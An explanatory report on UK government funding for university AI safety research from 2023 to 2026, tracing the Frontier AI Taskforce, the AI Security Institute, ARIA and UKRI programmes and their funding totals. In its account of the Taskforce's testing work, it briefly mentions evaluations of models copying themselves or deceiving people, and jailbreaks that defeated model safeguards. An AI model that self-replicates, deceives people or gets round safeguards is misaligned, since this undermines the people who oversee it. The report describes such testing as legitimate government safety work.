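# UK government funding for university AI safety research, from the 2023 Frontier AI Taskforce to the AI Opportunities Action Plan

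## How UK public money reaches university AI safety groups

The UK government pays for research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) at British universities, mostly through intermediary public bodies. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and governments under two further prime ministers have since added money. Sunak's ministers said the funding was for safety, while Keir Starmer's, from early 2025, said it was for security and economic growth.

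A typical university group has one or two permanent academics, a few researchers on fixed-term contracts and some PhD students. It relies on outside money for nearly everything except the academics' own salaries. It can seldom tell from a minister's announcement how much of a new fund it could apply for, because that depends on which body holds the money and what that body counts as safety research.

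### Dates and ministers

| Date | Event | Prime minister | Chancellor | Technology secretary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | Government announces the Foundation Model Taskforce, forerunner of the AI Safety Institute | Rishi Sunak | Jeremy Hunt | Michelle Donelan |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Sunak hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park | Rishi Sunak | Jeremy Hunt | Michelle Donelan |
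| 5 July 2024 | Labour takes office after the general election | Keir Starmer | Rachel Reeves | Peter Kyle |
| 13 January 2025 | Government publishes the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth through AI | Keir Starmer | Rachel Reeves | Peter Kyle |
| 14 February 2025 | AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute | Keir Starmer | Rachel Reeves | Peter Kyle |
| 11 June 2025 | Reeves sets departments' budgets for several years in the Spending Review | Keir Starmer | Rachel Reeves | Peter Kyle |
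| 20 July 2026 | Burnham succeeds Starmer and breaks up the technology department | Andy Burnham | John Healey | Post abolished |
| 28 October 2026 | Healey presents the Budget | Andy Burnham | John Healey | None |

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025 and left with Starmer's government, so she held the post at none of these dates.

In July 2026, Burnham became prime minister after Starmer resigned, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham keeps Mahmood and Nandy as Narayan joins cabinet*. Healey is now chancellor and Reeves is no longer in government, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026). The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run science and AI policy since 2023, ceased to exist. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office,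 and support for research to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that the post of technology secretary was also abolished. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attends cabinet and works for both departments.

In Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". In the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, the society's president, Paul Nurse, insisted that science must not become a junior partner in the new department. For university groups, the practical change is that two departments now answer for the Institute and the research councils, where one secretary of state used to answer for both.

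### The routes

The most direct route starts inside government, with the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and also pays outsiders for research. It can give a university a grant, which supports research the academics proposed, or sign a contract, which buys a defined piece of work such as a set of tests. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* described the Institute in 2025 as a DSIT directorate, meaning part of the department rather than a separate agency. Ministers have more say over this route than any other, because they can choose a scheme's subject, budget and name, and can close it. But officials and outside reviewers choose the winners, using criteria the government wrote.

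Far more money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that contains the research councils and Innovate UK, which supports research in companies. For the four financial years from 2026/27, DSIT (2025) allocated £38.6bn to UKRI and £240m to the Institute. UKRI's money has to cover every discipline from archaeology to particle physics. Most academic AI research falls under the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). In a typical EPSRC competition, the council publishes a call, academics submit proposals, other academics review them and a panel ranks them. The council then funds the proposals in ranked order until the money runs out.

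Ministers do not choose between individual proposals. Under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, they must have regard to the Haldane principle, which holds that expert judgement of quality and likely impact should decide which proposals are funded. Ministers do control the total budget and can assign parts of it to particular themes. DSIT's allocation to UKRI included money for work on the department's behalf, for instance on critical technologies. UKRI also took on delivery of up to £137m of DSIT's plan for AI in science, according to the UK Government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. A minister who wants safety research from UKRI can therefore fund a competition on that theme, but must then accept the proposals that academics submit and reviewers favour. If the theme is broad, the winning projects may include very little work on frontier models, even if nobody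 decided to exclude it.

PhD funding follows a similar route. UKRI funds centres for doctoral training, each of which recruits a group of PhD students in one field every year. Ministers can announce a field and a number of students, the council selects the centres, and the academics who run each centre choose the students and decide their topics. Because a centre recruits for several years and each PhD takes about four, one government's decision continues to affect research under the next.

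Researchers receive publicly funded computing power as machine time rather than cash. A group applies for hours on the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers, and the money goes to the host site, the chip supplier and the electricity company. Ministers decide on the machines and their locations, and whoever runs the calls for access decides who may use them. Headline figures are easiest to misread on this funding route. For example, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported a pledge in the 2025 Spending Review of up to £750m for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, but that sum is not income for any safety group there.

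The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is the funder most independent of ministers. Parliament created it in 2022 to fund high-risk research. Its programme directors, many of whom come from outside government, each choose a problem and spend a budget on it. Ministers fund the agency, appoint its chair and can give it directions on national security, but they do not select its programmes. According to DSIT, its budget will rise from £184m in 2025/26 to a planned £400m in 2029/30.

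An example from November 2025 shows how much freedom this gives. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed its AI safety programme, recounts dropping a planned £18m grant shortly before applications closed. He had told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that the competition would more likely than not produce no winner, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. Dalrymple does not mention any minister being involved.

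### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple's programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59m, and ministers did not direct how it was spent. Its original aim was to build what ARIA called a gatekeeper, an AI system that would use scientific models of the world and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with numerical guarantees like those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 theory projects. UK universities lead 13 of them, including three at Oxford, and the other nine belong to universities in Pisa and Tallinn, small companies, non-profits and independent researchers. Nine more teams worked on applications, and the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) lists two of those projects as Oxford's. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. According to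 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's aim since May 2026 has been to produce open-source tools with which AI agents can write software and prove it correct, mainly for cybersecurity. ARIA let the existing application projects finish but cancelled the follow-up competition they might have entered. It replaced the competition with a £20m call, which ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes as meant for three to six teams at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each. Universities may apply, but the winners must build production-grade software in eight-week cycles, which suits a software company better than most university departments. ARIA has yet to name the winners of the first round.

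### Announced, allocated, awarded, spent

Public money passes through four stages, and the amount at one stage cannot be used to predict the amount at the next. A minister announces a sum by promising it in public, and a department allocates it by setting it in a budget for a particular body and year. The funder then awards the money by granting it to a named recipient, and spends it by paying it out.

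In June 2025 Reeves pledged ARIA at least £1bn, and that October DSIT allocated it £1.22bn over four years. Even that allocation was provisional. DSIT warned that it might move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend and drop disappointing work, and that its figures would not necessarily match what it spent. ARIA's £18m grant stopped after the first stage. ARIA (2025) had published the sum, the conditions and a closing date, but the grant never had a recipient.

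Funding announcements also overlap. Civil Service World reported £2bn in the Spending Review for the AI Opportunities Action Plan and £240m for the Institute, but the £240m is part of the £2bn.

Universities can receive much less than the sum announced. In an invented example, a minister announces a £10m fund for AI safety research. The department budgets only £9m, because the last £1m is planned for a year that has no budget yet. The agency in charge keeps £1m for staff and reviewers and spends £2m on computing time from a commercial supplier. It awards the remaining £6m as grants, £2m to companies and charities and £4m to universities. One university cannot find a researcher to hire and another starts a year late, so the universities have received only £3m when the fund closes, although nobody has lied about the sums. UK grants also usually pay less than a project's full cost. At UKRI's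 standard rate of 80 per cent, universities that receive £3m must add about £750,000 of their own.

### What counts as safety research

The amount also depends on what one counts. Narrow AI safety is research on preventing severe harm from the most capable AI systems. It includes alignment (making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend), tests for dangerous capabilities, and work on safeguards. In UK policy since February 2025, AI security has meant work on AI risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Responsible AI is the research councils' broad label for work on fairness, accountability, trust, law and the social effects of AI.

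ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme contains an example close to each of narrow AI safety, AI security and responsible AI. Alessandro Abate's project at Oxford, SAINT, seeks mathematical proof that an AI agent will keep to a stated specification. This is narrow AI safety because the project examines the AI system itself. A team under the new cybersecurity call might build a firewall for the connections between power stations, a use that Dalrymple has suggested, and prove that it has no exploitable flaw. That project would count as AI security because the firewall is ordinary software, and AI is a tool for both the attacker and the builder. At Warwick, Markus Brill studies how to combine many people's differing preferences about the safety of AI systems into one collective choice. His work is among the programme's social and governance projects, but his question of whose preferences should count,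 and how, would also fit a competition on responsible AI.

The whole £59m would count as safety funding under a broad definition, but a strict one would include SAINT, exclude the firewall and leave Warwick uncertain. Some work also fits two categories. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is narrow AI safety by its method and AI security by its subject. In the cases below, such work counts as narrow AI safety.

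### The funding record

Each case closes with a funding record of three lines. For the invented fund above, and supposing that £1.5m of the universities' £4m went to alignment and the rest to fairness in hiring software, it would read:

- Announced: £10m.
- Traceable to universities: £4m awarded, of which £3m spent.
- Narrow AI safety: £1.5m of the sum awarded.

A sum can be traced only if a public source gives both the university and the amount. Funders often name the university without giving the amount, which is then listed as "unknown" rather than zero. Spending on individual grants is even harder to find than awards, so most records show only the award.

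## The £100 million Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

On 24 April 2023 Sunak and Donelan announced £100m of "initial start-up funding" for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns from huge volumes of text, images or sound and can then perform many tasks. In the government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers said the Taskforce would invest the money in infrastructure for these models and in procurement for public services. They expected the first pilots within six months, gave healthcare and education as examples, and wanted the UK to have its own "sovereign" capabilities.

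Donelan also said the Taskforce would prioritise the safety and reliability of AI systems, which she called the greatest capability the UK could develop. But the technology minister Paul Scully (2023) put building foundation model capability first when he set out the purposes of the £100m in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer on 10 May.

In spring 2023, an academic working on AI safety could reasonably have concluded that the taskforce's money was not meant for academics. Ministers spoke of bringing together experts from government and industry, and did not mention universities. Their model was the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, a small unit led by a venture capitalist that quickly bought COVID-19 vaccines for the UK. The comparison suggested that the new body would hire and buy rather than invite academics to submit proposals.

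### From building models to testing them

In June the government appointed as chair Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had co-written an annual survey of AI since 2018 and was a visiting professor at University College London. He took no pay and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a key focus for the next few months would be safety research, in time for an international summit later that year. The government now listed academia alongside government and industry as a source of expertise, and AI companies had promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. Only the safety work had to be ready for the summit, though Sunak still talked about growth and better public services.

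The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. In its first progress report, it described its mission as building a research team inside government that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Hogarth, who wrote the report, justified the new name by the risks, arguing that a model that wrote software nearly as well as a person could make cyber-attacks worse, and that one that was good at biology could make biological threats worse. He wanted a neutral body to run the tests, since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". He reported no public-service pilots and no plan to train a British model.

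Five days later, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Baroness Harding asked Hogarth whether the Taskforce was now about reducing risks rather than creating opportunities for the UK. He said it was not, and called the issue "a sequencing challenge". He had put national security risks first and would build up the other areas alongside them. Some people still expected the Taskforce to make models itself. On 20 September, ministers were asked in the Lords how they were helping it to "build safe and reliable frontier AI models". Viscount Camrose (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began his answer by restating the Taskforce's £100m funding and new name.

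The Taskforce never reached the later items in Hogarth's sequence. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave safety research and testing to the new Institute, the Taskforce's successor. The other core parts of the mission, finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening UK capability, stayed in the department as policy work. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), from December, an MP asked Donelan whether investment in public computing power was a first step towards a sovereign large language model. She said no, and that the priority was getting AI into public services. The Cabinet Office and No. 10 had set up a separate unit to look into that.

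It is unclear whether any of the £100m moved with the public-service and capability work when the work was split up. DSIT did not explain this in the founding paper, but claimed that, with the £100m, the UK was "providing more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". In April, ministers had promised to invest the same £100m in infrastructure and procurement. They were now counting all of it as safety funding, without publishing a breakdown to justify this.

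### What the money bought

Hogarth told the Lords committee that the Taskforce had spent its money in its first 11 weeks primarily on recruiting AI researchers, and that it had 10 people "with real frontier expertise". When Harding remarked that "£100 million does buy you quite a lot of them", Hogarth replied that they were some of the hardest people in the world to hire, because private companies were offering them ten times as much. A written answer on Parallel Parliament, dating from when the body was still called the Frontier AI Taskforce, put the number of researchers at 14.

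In his reports, Hogarth preferred to count years of experience. In the second report, published on 30 October, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) claimed that its research capacity had tripled in seven weeks. Hogarth (2024) published the third, *AI Safety Institute*, the following February, after the Taskforce had been renamed. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its *Fourth progress report* in May.

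| Date | Researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience | Partner organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | Not given |
| September 2023 | 10 | Over 50 | First four announced |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 | 11 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 | Over 20 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given | Not given |

The experience figure is a weak measure. One professor can add as much to it as several younger engineers, and Hogarth did not explain whether someone who kept a university job counted in full. The figure rose by only 18 years between November and January, after rising by about 100 in the seven weeks before the summit. Two of the early academic and outside advisers left in that period, which may partly explain the slowdown.

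Salaries for a team of this size cannot have used up £100m. If each of the 23 researchers in February 2024 cost £200,000 a year in pay, pension and overheads, a generous figure for the civil service, the research team would have cost £4.6m a year. Even allowing for the civil servants who worked beside them, most of the £100m must have gone on something else, gone unspent in those months, or moved to other parts of DSIT. Baroness Stowell, the chair of the Lords committee, told Hogarth she assumed he did not mean that the money was all going on salaries. He answered that he was only describing the spending so far.

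The Taskforce also had an advisory board, whose first seven members included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the leading alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Anne Keast-Butler, director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Bengio was the only AI academic on the board, and he worked in Montreal. Harding complained that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. In reply, Hogarth could point only to Helen Stokes-Lampard, a GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. In October he recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, but by February she and the Institute had agreed to find other ways of working together.

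The main product was testing. At the summit, staff gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. In December Donelan told MPs that the team had evaluated some earlier models but was still waiting for the next generation. By February it had started testing models before their release, in four areas:

- misuse, meaning chiefly help with chemical and biological weapons or with cyber-attacks
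- effects on individuals and society
- the ability of systems to act on their own, for instance by copying themselves or deceiving people
- the strength of the safeguards that companies build into their models.

Most of this work is AI safety in the narrow sense, though the research on individuals and society overlaps with what the research councils call responsible AI. In May 2024 the Institute published its first technical results, from tests on publicly available models. It found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's rules, could defeat the safeguards. It also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for free. University groups could use Inspect the same day without applying, so it was one of the few things produced with the £100m that were equally available to all of them.

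### Eleven partners and no university

Outside organisations supplied much of the expertise that the small team lacked. By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had 11 partners, and Hogarth (2023) said in *Frontier AI Taskforce* that they covered biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. The non-profit OpenMined, one of the 11, named them all when it announced its own partnership.

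| Partner | What it is or does |
|---|---|
| Advai | British company that tests AI systems |
| Apollo Research | AI safety organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models |
| ARC Evals | Non-profit that tests whether models can copy themselves and adapt; later became METR |
| Center for AI Safety | Non-profit that does safety research and supports other researchers |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Non-profit that sent its two founders on secondment to design social tests |
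| Faculty | British AI company |
| Gryphon Scientific | American biosecurity consultancy |
| OpenMined | Non-profit that builds software for controlled access to data and models |
| RAND | American non-profit research institute |
| Redwood Research | American non-profit AI safety laboratory |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity research and consulting firm |

None of them is a university. By February the network had grown to over 20. The newcomers Hogarth named, Fuzzy Labs, Pattern Labs and FutureHouse, are not universities either, but he left several others unnamed, so a university may have joined by then.

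Universities could still offer to help, because his first report invited any organisation to fill in an online form, and individual researchers could apply for jobs. The likeliest explanation is the timetable. The first partnerships came eight weeks before the summit. A university group would normally have needed to win a grant, advertise a post and wait for the new researcher to arrive, and the summit would have been over by then. ARC Evals had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas few academics had ever had access to one to practise on.

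Neither of the 2023 reports gives a price for any of the partnerships, and some may have involved no payment. The Institute did buy research by contract. In early 2024 DSIT (2024) published a contract notice for "tool-enabled bio evals" (biology tests for models that can use software tools), classed as research and development services. A university can bid for a contract like that, but academics who wanted to pursue their own questions needed grants. None of Hogarth's first three reports mentions a grant competition.

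### Academics inside government

Universities took part by lending staff. Yarin Gal, an associate professor who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became the Taskforce's research director in September 2023 and kept his university post. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge whose group worked on deep learning and alignment, helped plan the research programme before the summit, in a role that Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* (2023) described as consultative. He returned to academic work and AI safety campaigning after six months. In February 2024 Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined as a research director to lead work on societal impacts. That spring Shahar Avin came on secondment from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to Computing's *UK announces £8.5m grant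 'to push boundaries of AI safety research'*.

The case for this arrangement is that companies had agreed to open their models to the government but had made no such promise to universities. Academics who joined could study systems that their university colleagues could not, with help from national security staff who knew things about weapons that no university may publish. Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, told the Lords committee that most of the leading work was happening in industrial laboratories with very large budgets for staff and chips, so the government could not tackle it in its usual way. If she was right, dividing £100m among many university departments might have produced many papers but no team able to test a new model in the weeks before its release.

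Academics also gained influence. From February 2024, two of the Institute's three research directors were from Oxford, and the third, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Krueger had a say in what the government studied first, which is more influence than most grant-holders get. But these benefits went to a handful of people at two universities already strong in the field. An alignment researcher at a smaller university had no colleague at the Institute, and gained little from Gal's access to unreleased models if Gal could not discuss what he had seen.

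Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same hearing that an organisation that puts its experts in one central group will absorb new technology quickly but struggle to pass the knowledge on. He was referring to government departments, but the difficulty is at least as great for universities, which had no formal part in the Taskforce. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a British company with a commercial interest in openly available models, wanted funding spread across the whole field instead. He pointed out that France had recently put €40m into open-source AI development.

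The opposing view is that the Taskforce drained people from universities. The best evidence for this comes from Hogarth, who told the Lords that his team had been asking people "to leave their jobs at some of these great academic institutions" or at AI companies. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, had paused his PhD to work there. Donelan told MPs of a claim that everyone who truly understood frontier AI would fit into one train carriage. In a field that small, losing one supervisor for two days a week can delay several PhDs.

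The size of the drain is harder to judge. Most of the recruits Hogarth named came from companies and non-profits. Irving came from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI, and others from Microsoft and Redwood Research. Hogarth did not say where most of the junior researchers had worked, and a university group would miss junior researchers most because they do much of its research. Some of them would probably have left for industry anyway, at salaries that neither a university nor the civil service could match. Gal kept his post and Krueger returned to his, so those two groups did not lose their leaders permanently.

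On this evidence, the drain was real but probably small in 2023, and the access was valuable to the few who had it. The stronger objection is that a secondment does not pay for a new researcher unless the government reimburses the university and the university spends the money on a replacement. It is unclear from Hogarth's reports whether Oxford or Cambridge received anything for their academics' time; if they did not, they were subsidising the Taskforce.

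### What Bletchley changed

Sunak hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI posed significant risks. Nine leading AI companies agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release.

The main result for funding was that the temporary Taskforce became a permanent body. Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October, a week before the delegates arrived, although Hogarth's February report presented the change as an outcome of the summit. On 2 November, DSIT published the Institute's founding paper, and Donelan (2023) told Baroness Stowell in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the Taskforce was moving to a more permanent structure. Hogarth stayed as chair, and his research team became the core of the Institute.

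DSIT said in the paper that the Institute would receive a continuation of the Taskforce's 2024 to 2025 funding "as an annual amount for the ...", provided it showed that it still needed public money at that level. DSIT gave no figure for 2024 to 2025, so readers could not work out the annual sum from the paper. It also did not mention inflation, which would make a fixed sum buy less each year.

This promise did not allocate any money, since departments had no settled budgets beyond March 2025. A general election was due before then, and the winner would decide whether the Institute had demonstrated its need. The Labour government later set the actual budgets for the years after March 2025. Even so, a promise lasting to 2030 mattered to an academic with an offer from the Institute, because it is much easier to leave a university, or take long leave from one, for an employer expected to exist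 in six years.

The testing agreement also led the Institute to put spending on staff and computing power ahead of grants to outsiders, because it needed both ready whenever a company submitted a new model. DSIT promised the Institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, which included the Isambard-AI supercomputer at Bristol and was also meant for the wider research community.

The Institute's founding paper supported working with universities but gave few details. DSIT wrote that companies too often kept advanced AI out of academics' reach, and that the Institute would form partnerships with leading academics and bring outside researchers together. It would concentrate on research that neither academia nor industry could or would do. Its tests of societal impacts would build on existing work, including two UK research programmes, Responsible AI UK and Bridging Responsible AI Divides.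 DSIT did not commit a stated sum to any of this. Its definition of AI safety covered psychological, social and economic harm to individuals, so researchers on algorithmic bias had as much reason to hope for support as those on alignment.

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, with academics as writers and the Institute as secretariat. An advisory panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations first met in January 2024, and an interim version appeared that May. The writers were asked to summarise existing research. The project let academics present evidence to governments, but it did not fund experiments by university groups.

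### Spending that can and cannot be traced

The ordinary rules for public money applied to the Frontier AI Taskforce, despite the comparison with the Vaccine Taskforce. It was part of DSIT, whose most senior civil servant answered for its spending, and the Treasury's usual controls covered it, so it published no accounts of its own. Hogarth's first report referred readers to the department's annual accounts, which for the Taskforce's first year are in DSIT's *Annual report and accounts 2023–24* (2024). The National Audit Office (2024), which examines public spending for Parliament, put the spending of DSIT and its associated bodies at about £13bn that year. The entire £100m would have been less than one per cent of that.

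The clearest spending figure is for the summit, which cost DSIT £27.7m in the 2023/24 financial year, according to the department's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. DSIT did not say whether this came out of the £100m. The two-day summit cost the department more than three times as much as the £8.5m grant programme for safety research that the Institute launched in May 2024, after almost a year of hiring and testing.

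The Taskforce's and the Institute's reports and the founding paper do not show what happened to the rest. They do not give total spending for 2023/24 or 2024/25, or divide it between salaries, contracts and computing. They also record no payment to a university, either for research or for a seconded academic. DSIT may still have reimbursed Oxford for Gal's time or placed a small contract with a university department without announcing it.

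### Funding record

- Announced: £100m.
- Traceable to universities: unknown; none of the 11 partners named by October 2023 was a university.
- Narrow AI safety: unknown.

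## UKRI's responsible and trustworthy AI programmes of 2023 and 2024

On 14 June 2023, seven weeks after ministers announced the Taskforce and while it was hiring, UKRI awarded £31m to Responsible AI UK, a consortium led by the University of Southampton. The wider package, described in UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, also included £13m for 13 net zero projects, £8m for two fellowships at Oxford and £2m for 42 feasibility studies in businesses.

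Chloe Smith, acting technology secretary during Donelan's maternity leave, called the package a substantial investment in safe and responsible AI that complemented the planned summit and the Taskforce. Descriptions of the funded research varied. The UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research* referred to security, Times Higher Education's *Southampton to lead £31 million ethical AI research project* (2023) referred to ethics, and a report by the trade site Verdict referred to "AI safety projects". That August, the University of Southampton's *Southampton at heart of UK’s plans to become AI powerhouse* (2023) promised "safe and trustworthy" AI.

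UKRI designed the programme before the Taskforce existed. Its call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, closed on 23 February 2023, two months before Sunak and Donelan announced the Taskforce.

### Two older programmes

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) drew people and methods from Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, an earlier UKRI programme on machines, such as drones and robots, that act with little human control. Gopal Ramchurn, the Southampton professor who runs RAi UK, also directed the earlier programme's hub, according to RAi UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024), and several colleagues held posts in both programmes. In April 2023 the hub commissioned some small projects that led directly into the new programme. In one, researchers built a robot that nodded and blinked while people talked to it, and tested whether this made them trust it too much or tell it too much. In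 another, researchers studied whether the public would act on legal advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

The arts and humanities had their own programme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), led by the University of Edinburgh and funded by the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), another part of UKRI. In UKRI's *Becoming the programme director for Enabling a Responsible AI Ecosystem*, AHRC offered £3.5m over three years for an academic to run the programme with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society. Applicants needed experience working across the humanities, social science and technical subjects.

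### What the £31m was for

UKRI wanted one leadership team for the whole country. An expert panel screened the bids and a second panel interviewed the teams, without the usual round of written reviews. UKRI warned that bidders without links to its existing AI investments were unlikely to succeed. This favoured Ramchurn, who already ran one of those investments. A small alignment group funded by philanthropy would have had little chance of leading a winning bid.

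The call asked for AI that was fair, private, transparent, reliable, robust, safe and secure. Safety was one of these seven qualities, and was partly meant to encourage businesses and consumers to accept AI and use more of it. The grant runs from May 2023 to March 2028, a month short of five years. UKRI has since called it a four-year programme, while King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* gives its length as five years.

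The £31m may overstate what UKRI is paying. The call offered one award of up to £25m, to cover the standard 80 per cent of full cost, and £25m is 80 per cent of £31.25m. The University of Cambridge (2023) advertised the competition to its researchers with a total budget of £31.2m and the same £25m award. If the headline figure is the full cost, the universities must find about £6m themselves. However, UKRI also said it might add another £5m in the second year. That would have taken its contribution to £30m, so £31m in cash is also possible.

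UKRI suggested that the winning team divide the money about equally between its own leadership and research, further research by the consortium, and competitions for outside groups. Responsible AI UK was therefore a funder as well as a research project. In its first year it distributed £14.6m, and its 23 projects involved researchers from 28 UK universities. Eleven of the projects set up partnerships abroad, seven put existing research to use, three were large "keystone" projects and two were smaller "satellites". There were more than 370 applications, of which about 6 per cent succeeded.

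This arrangement put ministers two steps away from the choice of themes. UKRI chose the consortium, and the consortium chose its themes after consulting academics, companies, charities and officials at four public meetings and 22 roundtables. It held the last public meeting in Cardiff, three weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

### The keystone competition

Responsible AI UK opened its largest competition on 30 November 2023, four weeks after the summit. In UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, it offered up to £10m for three to five projects, each with a grant of between £2m and £3.5m and a maximum length of just under four years. Applicants had to address at least one of three themes:

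- responsible use of AI in organisations and economies
- reducing the harms of AI and increasing its benefits
- AI law and regulation in an international context.

Universities and other research bodies that UKRI recognises could apply, but companies and most non-profits could take part only as partners. Initial bids were due on 15 December and full applications on 16 February. A panel of the programme's leaders and external members sifted the initial bids. Reviewers from the responsible AI community assessed the full applications, and a final panel ranked them. The organisers also aimed to fund at least one project on each theme, so a high score did not guarantee a grant.

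An alignment project could have qualified in principle, because the theme on harms included AI safety. The organisers defined this as ensuring that a system "functions as intended" in ethical, legal, policy and technical terms, which is close to alignment. But they would not fund any project that lacked a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines. A group of computer scientists who wanted to study deception in frontier models would have had two weeks to find suitable lawyers or social scientists and submit an initial bid.

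Winners' spending could not differ from their plans by more than 5 per cent in any year, and they would lose any money they did not spend. A university that took months to hire a researcher therefore risked losing some of its funding.

### Three projects and five totals

In May 2024, UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* announced a total of £10.5m for three keystone projects, or about £3.5m each. UKRI had already set this money aside when it created Responsible AI UK, so adding the £12m to the earlier £31m counts most of the £12m twice.

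Marion Oswald at Northumbria University leads PROBabLE Futures, which studies AI tools in policing and the courts, many of which estimate probabilities. Oswald is concerned that a tool takes in information at one point in the justice system and affects somebody's life at another. For example, a judge might take as fact a score that a detective treated as a rough guide. Her team is working with police forces and others on a framework for handling the uncertainty in these estimates.

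Oswald is studying people who investigate crimes, which is responsible AI research. Responsible AI UK lists the work under "Defence and Security", so an official might count it as AI security, but the government uses that term for work on people who use AI to commit crimes.

Maria Liakata at Queen Mary University of London leads AdSoLve, a project on the weaknesses of LLMs in medicine and law. Judges in the UK may already use these models to summarise cases. Liakata warned that organisations were adopting them "without forethought for repercussion". Her team is building a benchmark, a standard set of tests that companies and charities can run themselves.

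AdSoLve comes closest to narrow AI safety because it tests the models, as the AI Security Institute does, but the two look for different failures. The Institute tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, while AdSoLve looks for failures that matter to a patient or a party in a court case. Such an error can be serious for that person, but a model need not be among the most capable in the world to make it. AdSoLve therefore also belongs under responsible AI.

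Simone Stumpf at Glasgow leads the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies project (PHAWM). Her team is building tools that regulators, professionals and the people affected could use to audit AI systems, a job usually done by specialists. The trial cases include predicting which patients will return to hospital, detecting hate speech, and using AI to help write Wikipedia articles on health in languages with few online resources. The audits mainly cover bias and invented information. This makes PHAWM the easiest of the three projects to classify, as responsible AI with no obvious claim to either of the other categories. Glasgow researchers are also involved in a second keystone project, according to the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects* (2024).

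The same announcement gives very different totals for safety, depending on the definition.

| What counts as safety | What is included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing severe harm from the most capable models | Nothing | £0 |
| Testing LLMs for failures in use | AdSoLve | About £3.5m |
| Testing LLMs, plus anything filed under security | AdSoLve and PROBabLE Futures | About £7m |
| Preventing any harm from AI | All three keystones | £10.5m |
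| Everything in the announcement | The keystones and both satellites | About £12m |

The second row slightly understates the total, because PHAWM also audits some generative AI. The satellite projects in the last row are £750,000 of research on public attitudes to AI and £650,000 of research on how responsible AI might raise productivity. Few people would call the productivity project safety research, but copying the headline figure would include it.

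### The February 2024 package

In February 2024, on the day the government published its response to the consultation on its AI regulation white paper, UKRI announced £100m for AI research. UKRI's *£19 million to accelerate trustworthy and responsible AI* describes the part for companies and their research partners to develop trustworthy AI products for particular industries. Some of this funding had also been announced before. The previous June, UKRI had promised that the best of its 42 feasibility studies would share "an additional £19 million", and the February grants match that promise in size and purpose.

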